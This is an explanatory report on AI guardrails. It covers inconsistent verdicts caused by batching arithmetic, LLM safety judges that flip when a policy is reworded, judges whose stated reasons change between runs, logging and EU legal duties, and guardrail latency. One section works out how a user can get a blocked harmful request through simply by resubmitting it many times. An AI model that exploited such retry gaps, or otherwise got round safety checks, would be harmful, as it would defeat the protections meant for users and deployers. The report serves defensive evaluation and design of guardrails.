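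A test set of obvious cases will therefore make a guardrail look more consistent than it is. For example, Jev scored most AdvBench prompts close to 1, so a repeat-run test on AdvBench alone would include few prompts whose verdicts are likely to flip.

It is unclear whether a busy server is riskier than a quiet one, or whether only the change between them matters. Fu and colleagues found larger shifts in larger batches, up to 16, the largest size they tested, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference in the typical shift between batches of 2 and 64.

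### How often judges disagree with themselves

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions. Each question came with two good answers, and the models were asked to pick the better one. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and another 10 times at temperature 0. The study's flip rate is the share of trials that disagreed with the majority verdict for that question.

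| | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

This measure gives lower numbers than comparing two submissions would. If 10% of trials on a question disagree with the majority, two randomly chosen trials will disagree with each other 18% of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 made both models more consistent, but GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent answers on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them it split evenly. Rounding may not be the only reason, because the study randomized the order of the two answers between trials, and a model that tends to pick whichever answer comes first would also seem inconsistent. The questions were also deliberately close calls, and most guardrail traffic is easier to judge.

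Most of the flips came from a minority of questions. GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate at temperature 1 was 13.3%, but its median was 4%, and on eight questions it gave the same answer all 50 times. Relying on the average alone would lead a deployer to overestimate the risk for most requests and badly underestimate it for a few.

A guardrail can give different verdicts on the same request. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that verdicts changed for 1.0% of resubmitted prompts with Jev and 4.0% to 8.6% of resubmitted cases with LLM judges. A deployer can't learn this from a vendor's accuracy score, even one from several runs. *BELLS-O* ran most of its guardrails five times, usually at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of their accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. But if 56 verdicts change from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right between two runs on 1,400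 prompts, accuracy stays the same even though 8% of the verdicts have changed.

A useful consistency test therefore compares verdicts item by item on the same input. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), recent Claude models were run ten times per prompt and gave the most common security verdict for that prompt about 81% of the time. The code under review may have differed between runs, in which case some of the changes in verdict were correct.

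The test should also use prompts of realistic length and run at both busy and quiet times. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of exactly 512 tokens, batching had no effect on one model, because the kernels happened to add the numbers in the same order. With most other combinations of length and batch size they tried, more than half of the logit gaps shifted. A vendor that tested only at a length like this could wrongly conclude that its guardrail is perfectly repeatable.

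### Why consistency matters

Inconsistent verdicts make it harder to test changes. Suppose a deployer upgrades a guardrail, reruns 1,000 test items and finds that 50 verdicts changed. If 40 verdicts also change between two runs of the old version, most of the 50 may have nothing to do with the upgrade. Before upgrading, the deployer should run the old version at least twice to learn how many changes to expect from chance.

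Consistency also matters for fairness, because two customers who ask the same question at different times can get different verdicts. If the blocked customer complains, a support worker who retries the prompt may see it pass and conclude that nothing went wrong.

The most serious problem is that people can simply try again. If a harmful request has probability p of passing on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in n tries is

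1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail blocks a request 95% of the time and each verdict is independent, a user who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The user doesn't need any skill at attacking guardrails or to change the wording.

One defense is to run the guardrail several times on each request and take the majority verdict. With three calls, the request passes only if at least two pass it. If each call independently passes it with probability p, this happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

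| Calls per request | Chance of passing per try | Chance of passing in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2% |

Three calls cost three times as much as one. A stricter rule, which blocks the request if any of the three calls blocks it, would cut the chance that a harmful request gets through to about 0.01% per try. But a harmless request with a 5% chance of being blocked on a single call would have a 14% chance under this rule.

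These figures assume independence, which is often false for two reasons. The first is that some requests pass more often than others. If 100 harmful requests each pass 5% of the time, about 64 of them will get through at least once in 20 tries. If 90 never pass and ten pass half the time, the average pass rate is still 5%, but only about ten will get through. A majority vote of three doesn't help with those ten, because each still passes half the time. Voting makes the result slightly worse for a request that passes 60% of the time, which would pass a vote of three 65% of the time.

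In Yagubyan's results, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 87% of the time on average, and 11 trials were enough to match it 95% of the time. For the less consistent half of the questions, even 15 trials matched it only 90% of the time.

Second, repeated calls may not be independent. At temperature 0, the remaining variation comes from the order in which numbers are added, and only a few orders are possible. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the kernels used the same order for all three. A user who resubmits a blocked prompt 20 times under similar conditions may be blocked every time. Likewise, a deployer who pays to send three copies of a prompt to the same server at once may learn no more than from a single call.

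### Making the arithmetic repeatable

A company that runs its own guardrail can remove the source of the variation. The most direct way is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. But generation was slower. Even after some optimization, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short outputs.

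SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, has since added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Even above temperature 0, the mode can make the model write the same text each time if the input and the seed (a number that fixes the random draws) stay the same.

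Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable results. When Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with ten ordinary requests and one that had to be deterministic, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. In a separate test with 12 requests arriving per second, the delay that 1% of requests exceeded rose from 13 seconds to 28.

LLM-42 generates text in the usual fast way, then checks it by replaying a fixed number of tokens at a time, always adding numbers in the same order, and comparing the results. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to that point and continues from the corrected token. Only requests marked as deterministic go through this check. When one of 11 requests was marked this way, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to its normal speed.

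MarginGate, the method from Chu and colleagues, saves more work by rechecking only the steps where the top two logits are close. They compared it with LLM-42 and with LayerCast, which does much of the arithmetic at higher precision. All three ran on the same GPU with batches of eight.

| Added running time | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 354% | 65% | 29% |
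| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 374% | 48% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (7B) | 345% | 72% | 85% |

MarginGate added less overhead than LLM-42 on the first two models but more on the third, a reasoning model whose top choices for the next token are often nearly tied, so MarginGate had to recheck about half of its steps. MarginGate's advantage also shrinks as batches grow. With 64 requests at a time, it added 74% to Llama's running time, compared with 107% for LLM-42.

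Running the whole model with 32-bit numbers is simpler, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation. It makes flips much rarer but doesn't fix the order of addition, so it can't guarantee the same verdict every time. They also tried training a model to make fewer close calls. This reduced the number of flips by 35%, but accuracy on math problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the largest gap at which a flip could occur didn't shrink.

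Almost all of these slowdowns come from models that write long replies. For a guard model that reads a prompt and writes one word, the delay before the first token is a better measure of the slowdown. Gond and colleagues measured that delay too, again at 12 requests per second. The median was 27 milliseconds in normal operation, 53 in SGLang's deterministic mode, and 45 with LLM-42 when every request had to be deterministic. The relative slowdown is large, but a user would hardly notice an extra 26 milliseconds. Deterministic arithmetic may therefore be fast enough for a guard model even where it's too slow for the chatbot behind it. An LLM judge that reasons at length would see a slowdown closer to that of models that write long replies.

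### Controls outside the model

A company that rents a guardrail through an API can't choose its kernels or number format, but it can ask for temperature 0 and a pinned version, which the vendor promises not to change. Pinning prevents surprise updates but doesn't stop variation from batching, and the vendor may still move the model to different hardware. A company that pins also misses improvements and has to retest everything when the vendor retires the version. Whether or not the version is pinned, the company can resubmit a fixed set of prompts every day, including some borderline ones, and investigate if more verdicts change than usual.

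Caching prevents exact retries from getting a new verdict. The system stores each verdict with a fingerprint of the input, the policy and the guardrail's version, and returns the stored verdict if the same input arrives again. Twenty identical tries then count as one, so the request in the earlier example would have a 5% chance of passing instead of 64%. However, adding a single space produces a new fingerprint, and so a new verdict. A cache also preserves mistakes, since a harmful prompt that passes by chance will keep passing for everyone. Storing only blocks avoids that problem, but a harmless prompt blocked by mistake would stay blocked however often the user retried it. A time limit on stored blocks, or a way to appeal, would help.

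With two thresholds, as described earlier, the deployer can escalate everything that scores between them for review. If this review band is wider than the largest shift in an item's score between two runs, no item can go from pass in one run to block in the other. Items near the edges of the band can still move in and out of review, which leads to an occasional extra check.

A guardrail can also combine the band with deterministic arithmetic. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a score from the normal, fast mode never differs from the deterministic score by more than 0.02. The guardrail could run everything in fast mode, then use deterministic mode to rerun only the items that scored between 0.58 and 0.62. The final verdict would always match the deterministic one. For example, an item with a fast score of 0.63 must have a deterministic score of at least 0.61, so both modes would block it.

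There appear to be no published measurements of this arrangement for guardrails, or of the overhead that caching and pinning add. Its main risk is that a limited test may underestimate the largest shift. For Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues calculated from measured shifts that rechecking every step with a logit gap below 1.81 should be enough, but a cutoff of 2.0 still missed some flips. Of the values they tried, only 4.0 caught them all. A deployer should therefore make the band considerably wider than the largest shift seen in testing.

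## Can a verdict be explained and checked afterwards?

A guardrail that always gives the same verdict can still be arbitrary. Suppose a policy forbids a shop's assistant to reveal customers' addresses, except to couriers, and a deterministic LLM judge always blocks a courier's request for an address. Then someone moves the exception from the end of the sentence to a list at the top of the policy, and the judge always allows the same request. Resubmitting the request would not expose this problem, because the verdict changes only when someone rewords the policy.

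### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call the property this judge lacks policy invariance and divide it into three principles. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should leave verdicts unchanged. Making a policy stricter or more lenient should make verdicts correspondingly stricter or more lenient. A judge whose verdicts didn't depend on the policy would fail this test. Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

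Some verdicts change even when nothing has been reworded, for the numerical reasons covered in the previous section. The study therefore subtracts those changes:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that flip under a rewrite − share that flip between identical reruns

The judges read trajectories, which are records of an AI agent's actions, and labeled each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. The pool held 300 trajectories from the ASSEBench collection, half of which people had labeled clear and half ambiguous, and 200 from the R-Judge collection. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other models judged 200 to 300 each. A separate language model rewrote the policy, and three people all had to agree that each version kept the original's force, scope, exceptions and three other features. All judges ran at temperature 0.

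| | Flips between identical reruns | Excess flips, sentences restructured | Excess flips, synonyms | Excess flips, exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

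After subtracting the baseline, moving the exceptions flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. The study's abstract gives this as the maximum, although restructuring sentences flipped 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Subtracting the baseline matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which would otherwise look like one of the least stable judges.

Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts across the four smaller judges. All but one of those 398 flips went from unsafe to safe, so the judges do respond to what a policy means. By Weng and colleagues' own figures, the switch flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, although they describe the two effects as comparable in strength.

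For the same four judges, 18% to 43% of all flips were on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. Weng and colleagues treat these shares as an upper bound because moving an exception may change which rule stands out. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which is easier to interpret, was between 2.7% and 6.5%. In one clear case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge wrongly labeled this unsafe on every rerun, but labeled it safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy.

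GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, had no excess flips, meaning that rewording caused no more flips than rerunning did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on clear cases, but those flips may be ordinary run-to-run variation. Their combined score places it below GPT-5.4-mini only because of these clear-case flips, so a buyer would learn more from the excess flip rate than from the combined score.

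The results also depend on the policy. With a second, differently organized policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four to the largest. Even adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review notes, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly toward unsafe. These figures appear to include ordinary variation, however. A deployer should keep such details in a log rather than in the judge's prompt.

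### From agent records to live filtering

Judges like these mostly score finished agent runs in benchmarks. A live guardrail usually checks a single prompt, reply or tool call, so the percentages may not apply to it. The mechanism should still apply to any guardrail that reads a written policy as it runs, including LLM judges and gpt-oss-safeguard. Typed decision models might be similarly sensitive to the wording of their questions, but Weng and colleagues didn't test any.

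Pattern rules, encoder classifiers and activation probes don't take a written policy as input, so rewording one can't change their verdicts. But the classifiers and probes depend on whatever policy the people who labeled their training data had in mind, and a deployer usually can't read or edit that.

A live policy's wording stays the same from one request to the next, so rewording can flip verdicts only when someone edits the policy, even just to tidy it up. Before publishing an edit that isn't meant to change any verdicts, the deployer can test it like a guardrail upgrade, by comparing the verdicts it flips with those that flip between two runs of the old policy. A person then needs to decide which verdict was intended for each flipped item, and the rule may need to be clearer.

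A second judge from another company could help find items whose verdicts depend on wording, because different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items. But pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of verdicts to begin with, so many of their disagreements would not be caused by wording.

### When the stated reasons change

An LLM judge can explain each verdict, which seems to be an advantage over a bare score. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested whether such explanations stay the same when a model judges the same text repeatedly. Four models each checked 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no questions, judging every text 90 times at temperature 0. The models with published sizes ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

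Across repeated runs, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the reasons often differed. Shergadwala extracted the key number, quotation or claim from each explanation, grouped the ones that matched, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. When the judge had to decide whether a review stayed within 200 words, that share was 19%. It might approve the same text once because it had 185 words and once because it had 192. A text has only one correct word count, so about four in five explanations must have contained a wrong number. When the judge had to find a specific phrase in the text, the share was 99%.

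Reasons that change between runs aren't always false. For subjective questions, such as whether a statement was action-oriented, the share ranged from 35% to 83%, but a judge that quotes "transform" in one run and "lead" in another may be right both times. The judges were also older models checking personnel texts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current safety judges. The false word counts still matter to anyone who plans to file explanations as evidence, because an auditor who saw only one would find a precise, plausible number and no sign that the next run would give a different one.

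Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for every rule it can check, such as a length limit or an exact phrase. A deployer can apply the same idea to explanations by requiring the judge to quote the offending passage and give the number of the rule it breaks. A simple program can then confirm that both exist. This will catch invented quotations, but the program can't tell whether the passage breaks the rule.

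Sometimes a policy supports more than one verdict. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied more than 193,000 past moderation decisions at Reddit, where both work. They gave a language model the content, the rules and a proposed decision. The model had to cite a rule, then say whether the decision followed from it. Around 80% of the cases that standard scoring counted as missed violations were defensible under the written rules. In a representative sample, the model found 18% of decisions ambiguous.

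When the researchers audited the same 37,286 decisions under more and less detailed versions of one community's rules, the more detailed version reduced the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points. These judgments also come from a language model, and Reddit hasn't used the method in live moderation. But the approach lets a reviewer ask which rule supports a decision and whether the opposite decision would be equally defensible, which is more useful than asking whether two people agree.

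### What rules and scores can explain

A verdict from a pattern rule can be explained more exactly than one from any other guardrail. If the rule blocked a message because 16 digits matched the format of a card number, anyone can find the digits and repeat the check by hand. The match fully explains the block, but it doesn't show that the message was harmful, since the digits might be an order number.

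Years later, a reviewer can still check that an item was blocked because its score of 0.91 exceeded the threshold of 0.60. The score doesn't identify the words responsible or the rule they broke, although separate scores for each category of harm narrow it down. A reviewer can learn more by deleting one passage at a time and rerunning the guardrail. If deleting a sentence lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.15, the block depended on that sentence. This test shows how the guardrail actually behaves, while a judge's written reasons may have little to do with how it reached the verdict.

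A judge's confidence in its final answer isn't a reliable guide either. O'Herlihy and Català found that it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the verdict reversed completely. The model writes its answer after reasoning that leads to it, and different reasoning could have made the opposite answer look just as certain. The earlier finding that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly vary applies only to a single step on identical text, so it doesn't rule out a reversal when the reasoning differs.

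### What a log needs

To replay a verdict, someone has to rebuild everything that influenced it.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, with earlier messages and any retrieved documents | Harmless extra text can change the verdict |
| The full policy and the prompt around it | So can the order of the exceptions |
| The model version, ideally with a fingerprint of its weights | A vendor can change a model without renaming it |
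| The threshold, and the treatment of labels such as "controversial" | These turn a score or label into a verdict |
| The original score or label, and the action taken | A reviewer needs something to compare the replay with |
| The serving configuration: temperature, seed, number format, software and hardware | Sampling and rounding can change the result |

The log should also record when the guardrail returned no usable verdict. In Weng and colleagues' test, the software couldn't read the format of about a fifth of Gemini 3 Flash's answers under the reworded policies, even after retries.

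Many systems keep logs that lack some of these items. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 artificial cases to test whether an agent's records can answer questions such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy. Methods that checked only whether a record existed wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases. Solozobov had deliberately removed information from many of the cases, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real logs fall short. Still, a buyer shouldn't accept "we log every decision" as an answer. A better test is to pick ten old verdicts and ask the vendor to reproduce them.

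A replay from a complete log should match exactly if the arithmetic is deterministic. If it isn't, a single mismatch proves little, but the reviewer can rerun the item 20 times to see whether the logged verdict is typical. A company that rents its guardrail may not be able to do this, because it can't record the weights or the hardware, and the vendor may have retired the model. It can still check that the logged score was above the logged threshold and that the policy in force contained the cited rule.

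Old logs are also useful for testing new policies. Solozobov notes that commercial products from Styra and Permit.io already replay past access decisions against changed rules. Their rules are written as code and give the same answer every time. Replaying past requests through an LLM judge would show which ones a new policy would have blocked, but the deployer would again have to subtract the verdicts that flip even when the policy is unchanged.

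### Privacy

The exact input is the most useful item in the log and also the most sensitive. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and a guardrail is especially likely to flag these messages. In the earlier example, guardrail A wrongly flagged about 10,000 requests a day, so keeping every flagged message for six months would mean storing around 1.8 million harmless ones.

Removing names and numbers before storage reduces the risk, but replaying the altered text may give a different verdict. The company could instead store only a fingerprint of the text. If a blocked customer complains and supplies the original message, the company can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and then replay it. This works poorly for investigating attackers, who have no reason to supply their messages. Someone with access to the log could also guess short messages by fingerprinting likely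 ones and looking for a match.

If a company stores only blocked messages, it can't investigate a harmful request that got through. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores, versions and thresholds for every item, since they take little space and reveal much less than the full text. The company can store the full text only for blocked and borderline items plus a small random sample of the rest, delete it sooner, and restrict who can read it. The sample will miss most rare failures, and avoiding that would require storing nearly everyone's conversations.

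### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and safety-related AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention thresholds or policy texts. A company could therefore comply without being able to replay a guardrail's verdicts.

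Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Companies that use high-risk systems must then keep logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes. Article 19 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers that control their systems' logs, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These rules would probably cover an assistant that screens job applicants, along with its guardrail, but probably not an ordinary shop chatbot.

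Another part of the AI Act takes effect earlier, on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that aren't meant for this but foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, which should reduce the risk "demonstrably". A provider that relies on a guardrail for this purpose therefore has good reason to keep evidence that it works.

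The Digital Services Act has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it requires every hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content. The statement covers the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts behind the decision. Online platforms, which also make users' content public, must send a copy without personal data to a public database. The database doesn't contain the content itself, so outsiders can't use it to reproduce verdicts.

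This duty clearly covers a social network whose guardrail removes a post. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that refuses a private prompt, since the refusal may not restrict any stored content. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 doesn't settle the question. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation subjects ChatGPT's search function to risk assessments, independent audits and other duties, and that many questions remain open.

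If a platform must give users a statement of reasons, copying an LLM judge's explanation into it is risky because the explanation may contain invented facts. A safer statement would name the rule, quote the passage judged to break it, and leave out any reasoning that nobody has checked. A program should first confirm that the quoted passage appears in the post.

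## How long can a check take, and what happens when it is too slow?

Even a consistent, well-documented verdict is of little use if it arrives after the customer has given up or the assistant has sent the refund. Three figures describe how long a guardrail takes. Average latency is the mean delay over many checks. Tail latency is the delay that only a small share of checks exceed. For example, 5% of checks take longer than the p95, and 1% take longer than the p99. Worst-case latency is a limit that the system's design enforces on every check. Testing can estimate the average and the tail, but it can't establish a worst case, because the next check may be slower than any before it.

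The slowest checks can take far longer than the average. AdvGuard is a guardrail that looks for attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, timed it on 1,000 consecutive queries. The average was 33 milliseconds, the p95 was 55 and the p99 was 99, three times the average. Only about ten queries were slower than the p99, so a second run could give a noticeably different figure. The average may also be too low, because AdvGuard processed 21.9 queries per second, or one every 46 milliseconds if they ran one at a time.

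### Many checks in one task

A delay that affects 1% of checks affects far more than 1% of tasks if each task needs many checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks exceeds its p99 is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of checks exceed the time limit, 18% of tasks that need 20 checks in a row will have at least one slow check. The figure is 5% for tasks with five checks and 63% for tasks with 100. To keep it to 1% for 20-check tasks, 99.95% of checks would have to stay within the limit. Measuring that takes a large test, because only one check in 2,000 would be too slow, and a test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none.

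The same formula applies when a deployer runs several guardrails on one item in parallel and waits for all of them. With three guardrails, the chance that at least one exceeds its p99 is about 3%.

Slow checks often occur together, because a busy server slows down everything it handles at that moment. Fewer tasks then contain a slow check, but the affected tasks contain several. A deployer also can't find the p99 for a whole task by multiplying the p99 of one check by the number of checks. Twenty AdvGuard checks would take about 660 milliseconds on average. Multiplying the p99 by 20 gives two seconds, which would greatly overstate the p99 of the total if the delays were independent. The reliable method is to time complete tasks.

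*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. On tasks from AgentDojo, StepGuard took an average of 600 milliseconds per call and checked 4.22 calls per task, which added 2.53 seconds, or about 7% of the time the task took. Two competing guard models needed about 900 milliseconds per call. An extra 2.5 seconds is easy to accept in a task of about 35 seconds, but these are averages, so an occasional task may have waited ten seconds.

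### What the published measurements cover

Most published figures are averages or medians. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (*ADAGUARD*, 2026) compare average delays for several guard models and for AdaGuard, an LLM judge they trained at the bank Capital One. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (*Persona Guardrail*, 2026) report medians for models they considered for a guardrail that Uber now uses in production. Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed open models of the same sizes as their own guards and quote the delays Meta gives for Prompt Guard 2.

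| Guardrail | Hardware and load | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | A100, 512 tokens | 19 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | A100, 512 tokens | 92 ms |
| 1.7B model, 14-token verdict | One B300, one user, writing only | 27 ms |
| 4B model, 14-token verdict | One B300, one user, writing only | 39 ms |
| AdvGuard | H100 or A100, 512 tokens, consecutive queries | 33 ms average, 99 ms p99 |
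| Uber's guardrail (30B) | Uber's own servers | 95 ms median |
| StepGuard (4B) | AgentDojo tasks | 600 ms average |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Four A100s | 0.83 s average |
| AdaGuard (4B), no reasoning | Four A100s | 2.64 s average |
| AdaGuard (4B), with reasoning | Four A100s | 11.55 s average |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), high reasoning | Four A100s | 62.97 s average |

The A100, H100 and B300 are NVIDIA GPUs, listed from oldest to newest. Only AdvGuard has a tail latency figure in this table. Nayan and colleagues used both H100s and A100s but don't say which they used for the test.

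Uber's figures show why a median isn't enough to judge whether a guardrail is fast enough. Pal and colleagues say they choose models by their p90, the delay that one check in ten exceeds, and they refer to a limit of 100 milliseconds. The model they chose has a median delay of 95 milliseconds, so half of its checks take longer than that, and the published figures don't show whether nine in ten finish within 100.

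Differences in speed between studies are weak evidence about the guardrails themselves. In the test by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma 9B took 1.32 seconds to write one token, almost 50 times as long as the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the B300 took to write 14. ShieldGemma is larger and ran on older hardware, and its time probably includes reading the input, but how the researchers ran the models may matter as much. Comparisons within one study are safer, though a deployer still has to repeat the measurement on its own servers.

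### Where the time goes

The delay of a check that ends in written text has four main parts:

delay = network + queueing + reading the input + (tokens written × time per token)

Running a guardrail on another company's computers adds network delay. Pal and colleagues tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept the models from consistently responding within 100 milliseconds. The team therefore considered only models that Uber could run itself.

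Queueing is the part that tests most often leave out. Suppose a guardrail handles one item at a time, takes 40 milliseconds for each, and receives requests at random moments. If it is busy for a share u of the time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check starts:

average wait = 40 ms × u / (2 × (1 − u))

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait plus check |
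|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| 80% | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| 90% | 180 ms | 220 ms |
| 95% | 380 ms | 420 ms |

When a server goes from 80% to 95% busy, it handles only 19% more requests, but the average delay more than triples. Real servers handle several requests at once, so the exact numbers differ, but waits rise in the same way as a server approaches its capacity. A test that sends one query at a time has no queue, so the delay it measures may be shorter than any customer sees at a busy hour.

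Sharing a GPU also slows the check itself. In the B300 test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote a 14-token verdict in 27 milliseconds for one user, but it would have needed 41 milliseconds with twelve users. A separate test by Manohararajah and Thangarasa implies 89 milliseconds with 16 users and conversations of about 16,000 tokens. These figures cover only the writing, so a complete check would take longer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are promoting a chip that they say would write the same verdict in 0.7 milliseconds, so they have an interest in making GPUs look slow. That chip doesn't exist yet, and they estimate better-tuned GPU software would cut its advantage by about half.

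How long a check takes depends on the length of the input. The figures for Prompt Guard 2 are for 512 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. If a deployer cut a 5,000-token document into ten pieces and checked them in turn, the larger version would need about 0.9 seconds. Checking the pieces in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

Model size is a poor guide to speed. At Uber, an 8-billion-parameter model had a median delay of 170 milliseconds, while the 30-billion-parameter model Uber chose had a median delay of 95 milliseconds. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. A 3-billion-parameter model was fastest, at 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests.

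### Which guardrails have predictable delays?

A guardrail's delay is easier to predict if the guardrail does a fixed amount of work. An encoder classifier reads the text once, up to a maximum length. An activation probe adds only a small calculation to the guarded model's work. A typed decision model's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of questions. Pattern rules are usually the fastest, but some matching software can take extremely long on certain combinations of pattern and text. Deployers can avoid this by choosing software whose running time grows only in proportion to the text's length.

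Guardrails that take earlier messages into account need a limit on how much they store. AdvGuard links each new query to the most similar earlier one to look for a series of attempts that would each seem harmless alone. It stores only the 20 riskiest groups of linked queries so that the work doesn't grow with the conversation, and the delay stayed stable across the 1,000 queries tested. When Nayan and colleagues linked each query to three earlier ones instead of one, the delay roughly tripled.

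A guard model that writes only a label also takes a fairly predictable amount of time. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, a typical verdict is 10 to 15 tokens long. StepGuard writes about 196 tokens per call because it also names the type of risk and explains unsafe verdicts. The extra tokens probably account for much of the 600 milliseconds it takes.

An LLM judge that reasons before answering has no natural limit. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard at three reasoning settings.

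| Reasoning setting | Tokens written | Average delay | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 8.1 s | 90.5 |
| Medium | 570 | 22.1 s | 90.0 |
| High | 1,600 | 63.0 s | 82.0 |

Each extra token took about 40 milliseconds, so the delay rose almost linearly with the length of the reasoning. In this test, the longest reasoning added 55 seconds and made the guardrail the least accurate.

AdaGuard checks each input against a list of policies. In its automatic mode, it first predicts which policies will be hard to apply, then writes out reasoning only for those. This reduced the average delay from 11.55 to 7.45 seconds, and average F1 was slightly higher, at 90.3 instead of 89.7. With reasoning switched off, F1 was 89.3 and the delay was 2.64 seconds, so the automatic mode added almost five seconds per check for one point of F1. It also doesn't shorten the worst case, because an input that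 seems hard under every policy still gets the full reasoning.

The only way to limit how long such a judge spends writing is to cap the number of tokens. At 40 milliseconds per token, a two-second limit allows 50 tokens. If the judge reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, it gives no verdict. The software can avoid this by stopping the reasoning a little earlier and forcing the judge to write a label. Asking for the label first would also work, but reasoning that comes after the verdict can't improve it.

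Even if a check does a fixed amount of work, the queue and the network can delay it indefinitely. A worst-case limit requires a timeout, which ends the wait after a set time even if no verdict has arrived.

### Checking a reply while the model writes it

With streaming, the size of the chunks determines how long the customer waits. At NeMo Guardrails' default of 200 tokens, a guarded model that writes 100 tokens per second takes two seconds to fill each chunk. Holding text back for the check delays the first words by those two seconds plus the time the check takes. If the text is shown immediately, the customer's device receives up to 200 unchecked tokens, plus whatever the model writes while the check runs.

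The next table shows the effect of other chunk sizes. It assumes the same writing speed, a check that takes 100 milliseconds, and no overlap between chunks.

| Chunk size | Wait for the first words, if held back | Unchecked tokens received, if shown at once | Checks for a 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.6 s | up to 60 | 20 |
| 200 tokens | 2.1 s | up to 210 | 5 |
| 500 tokens | 5.1 s | up to 510 | 2 |

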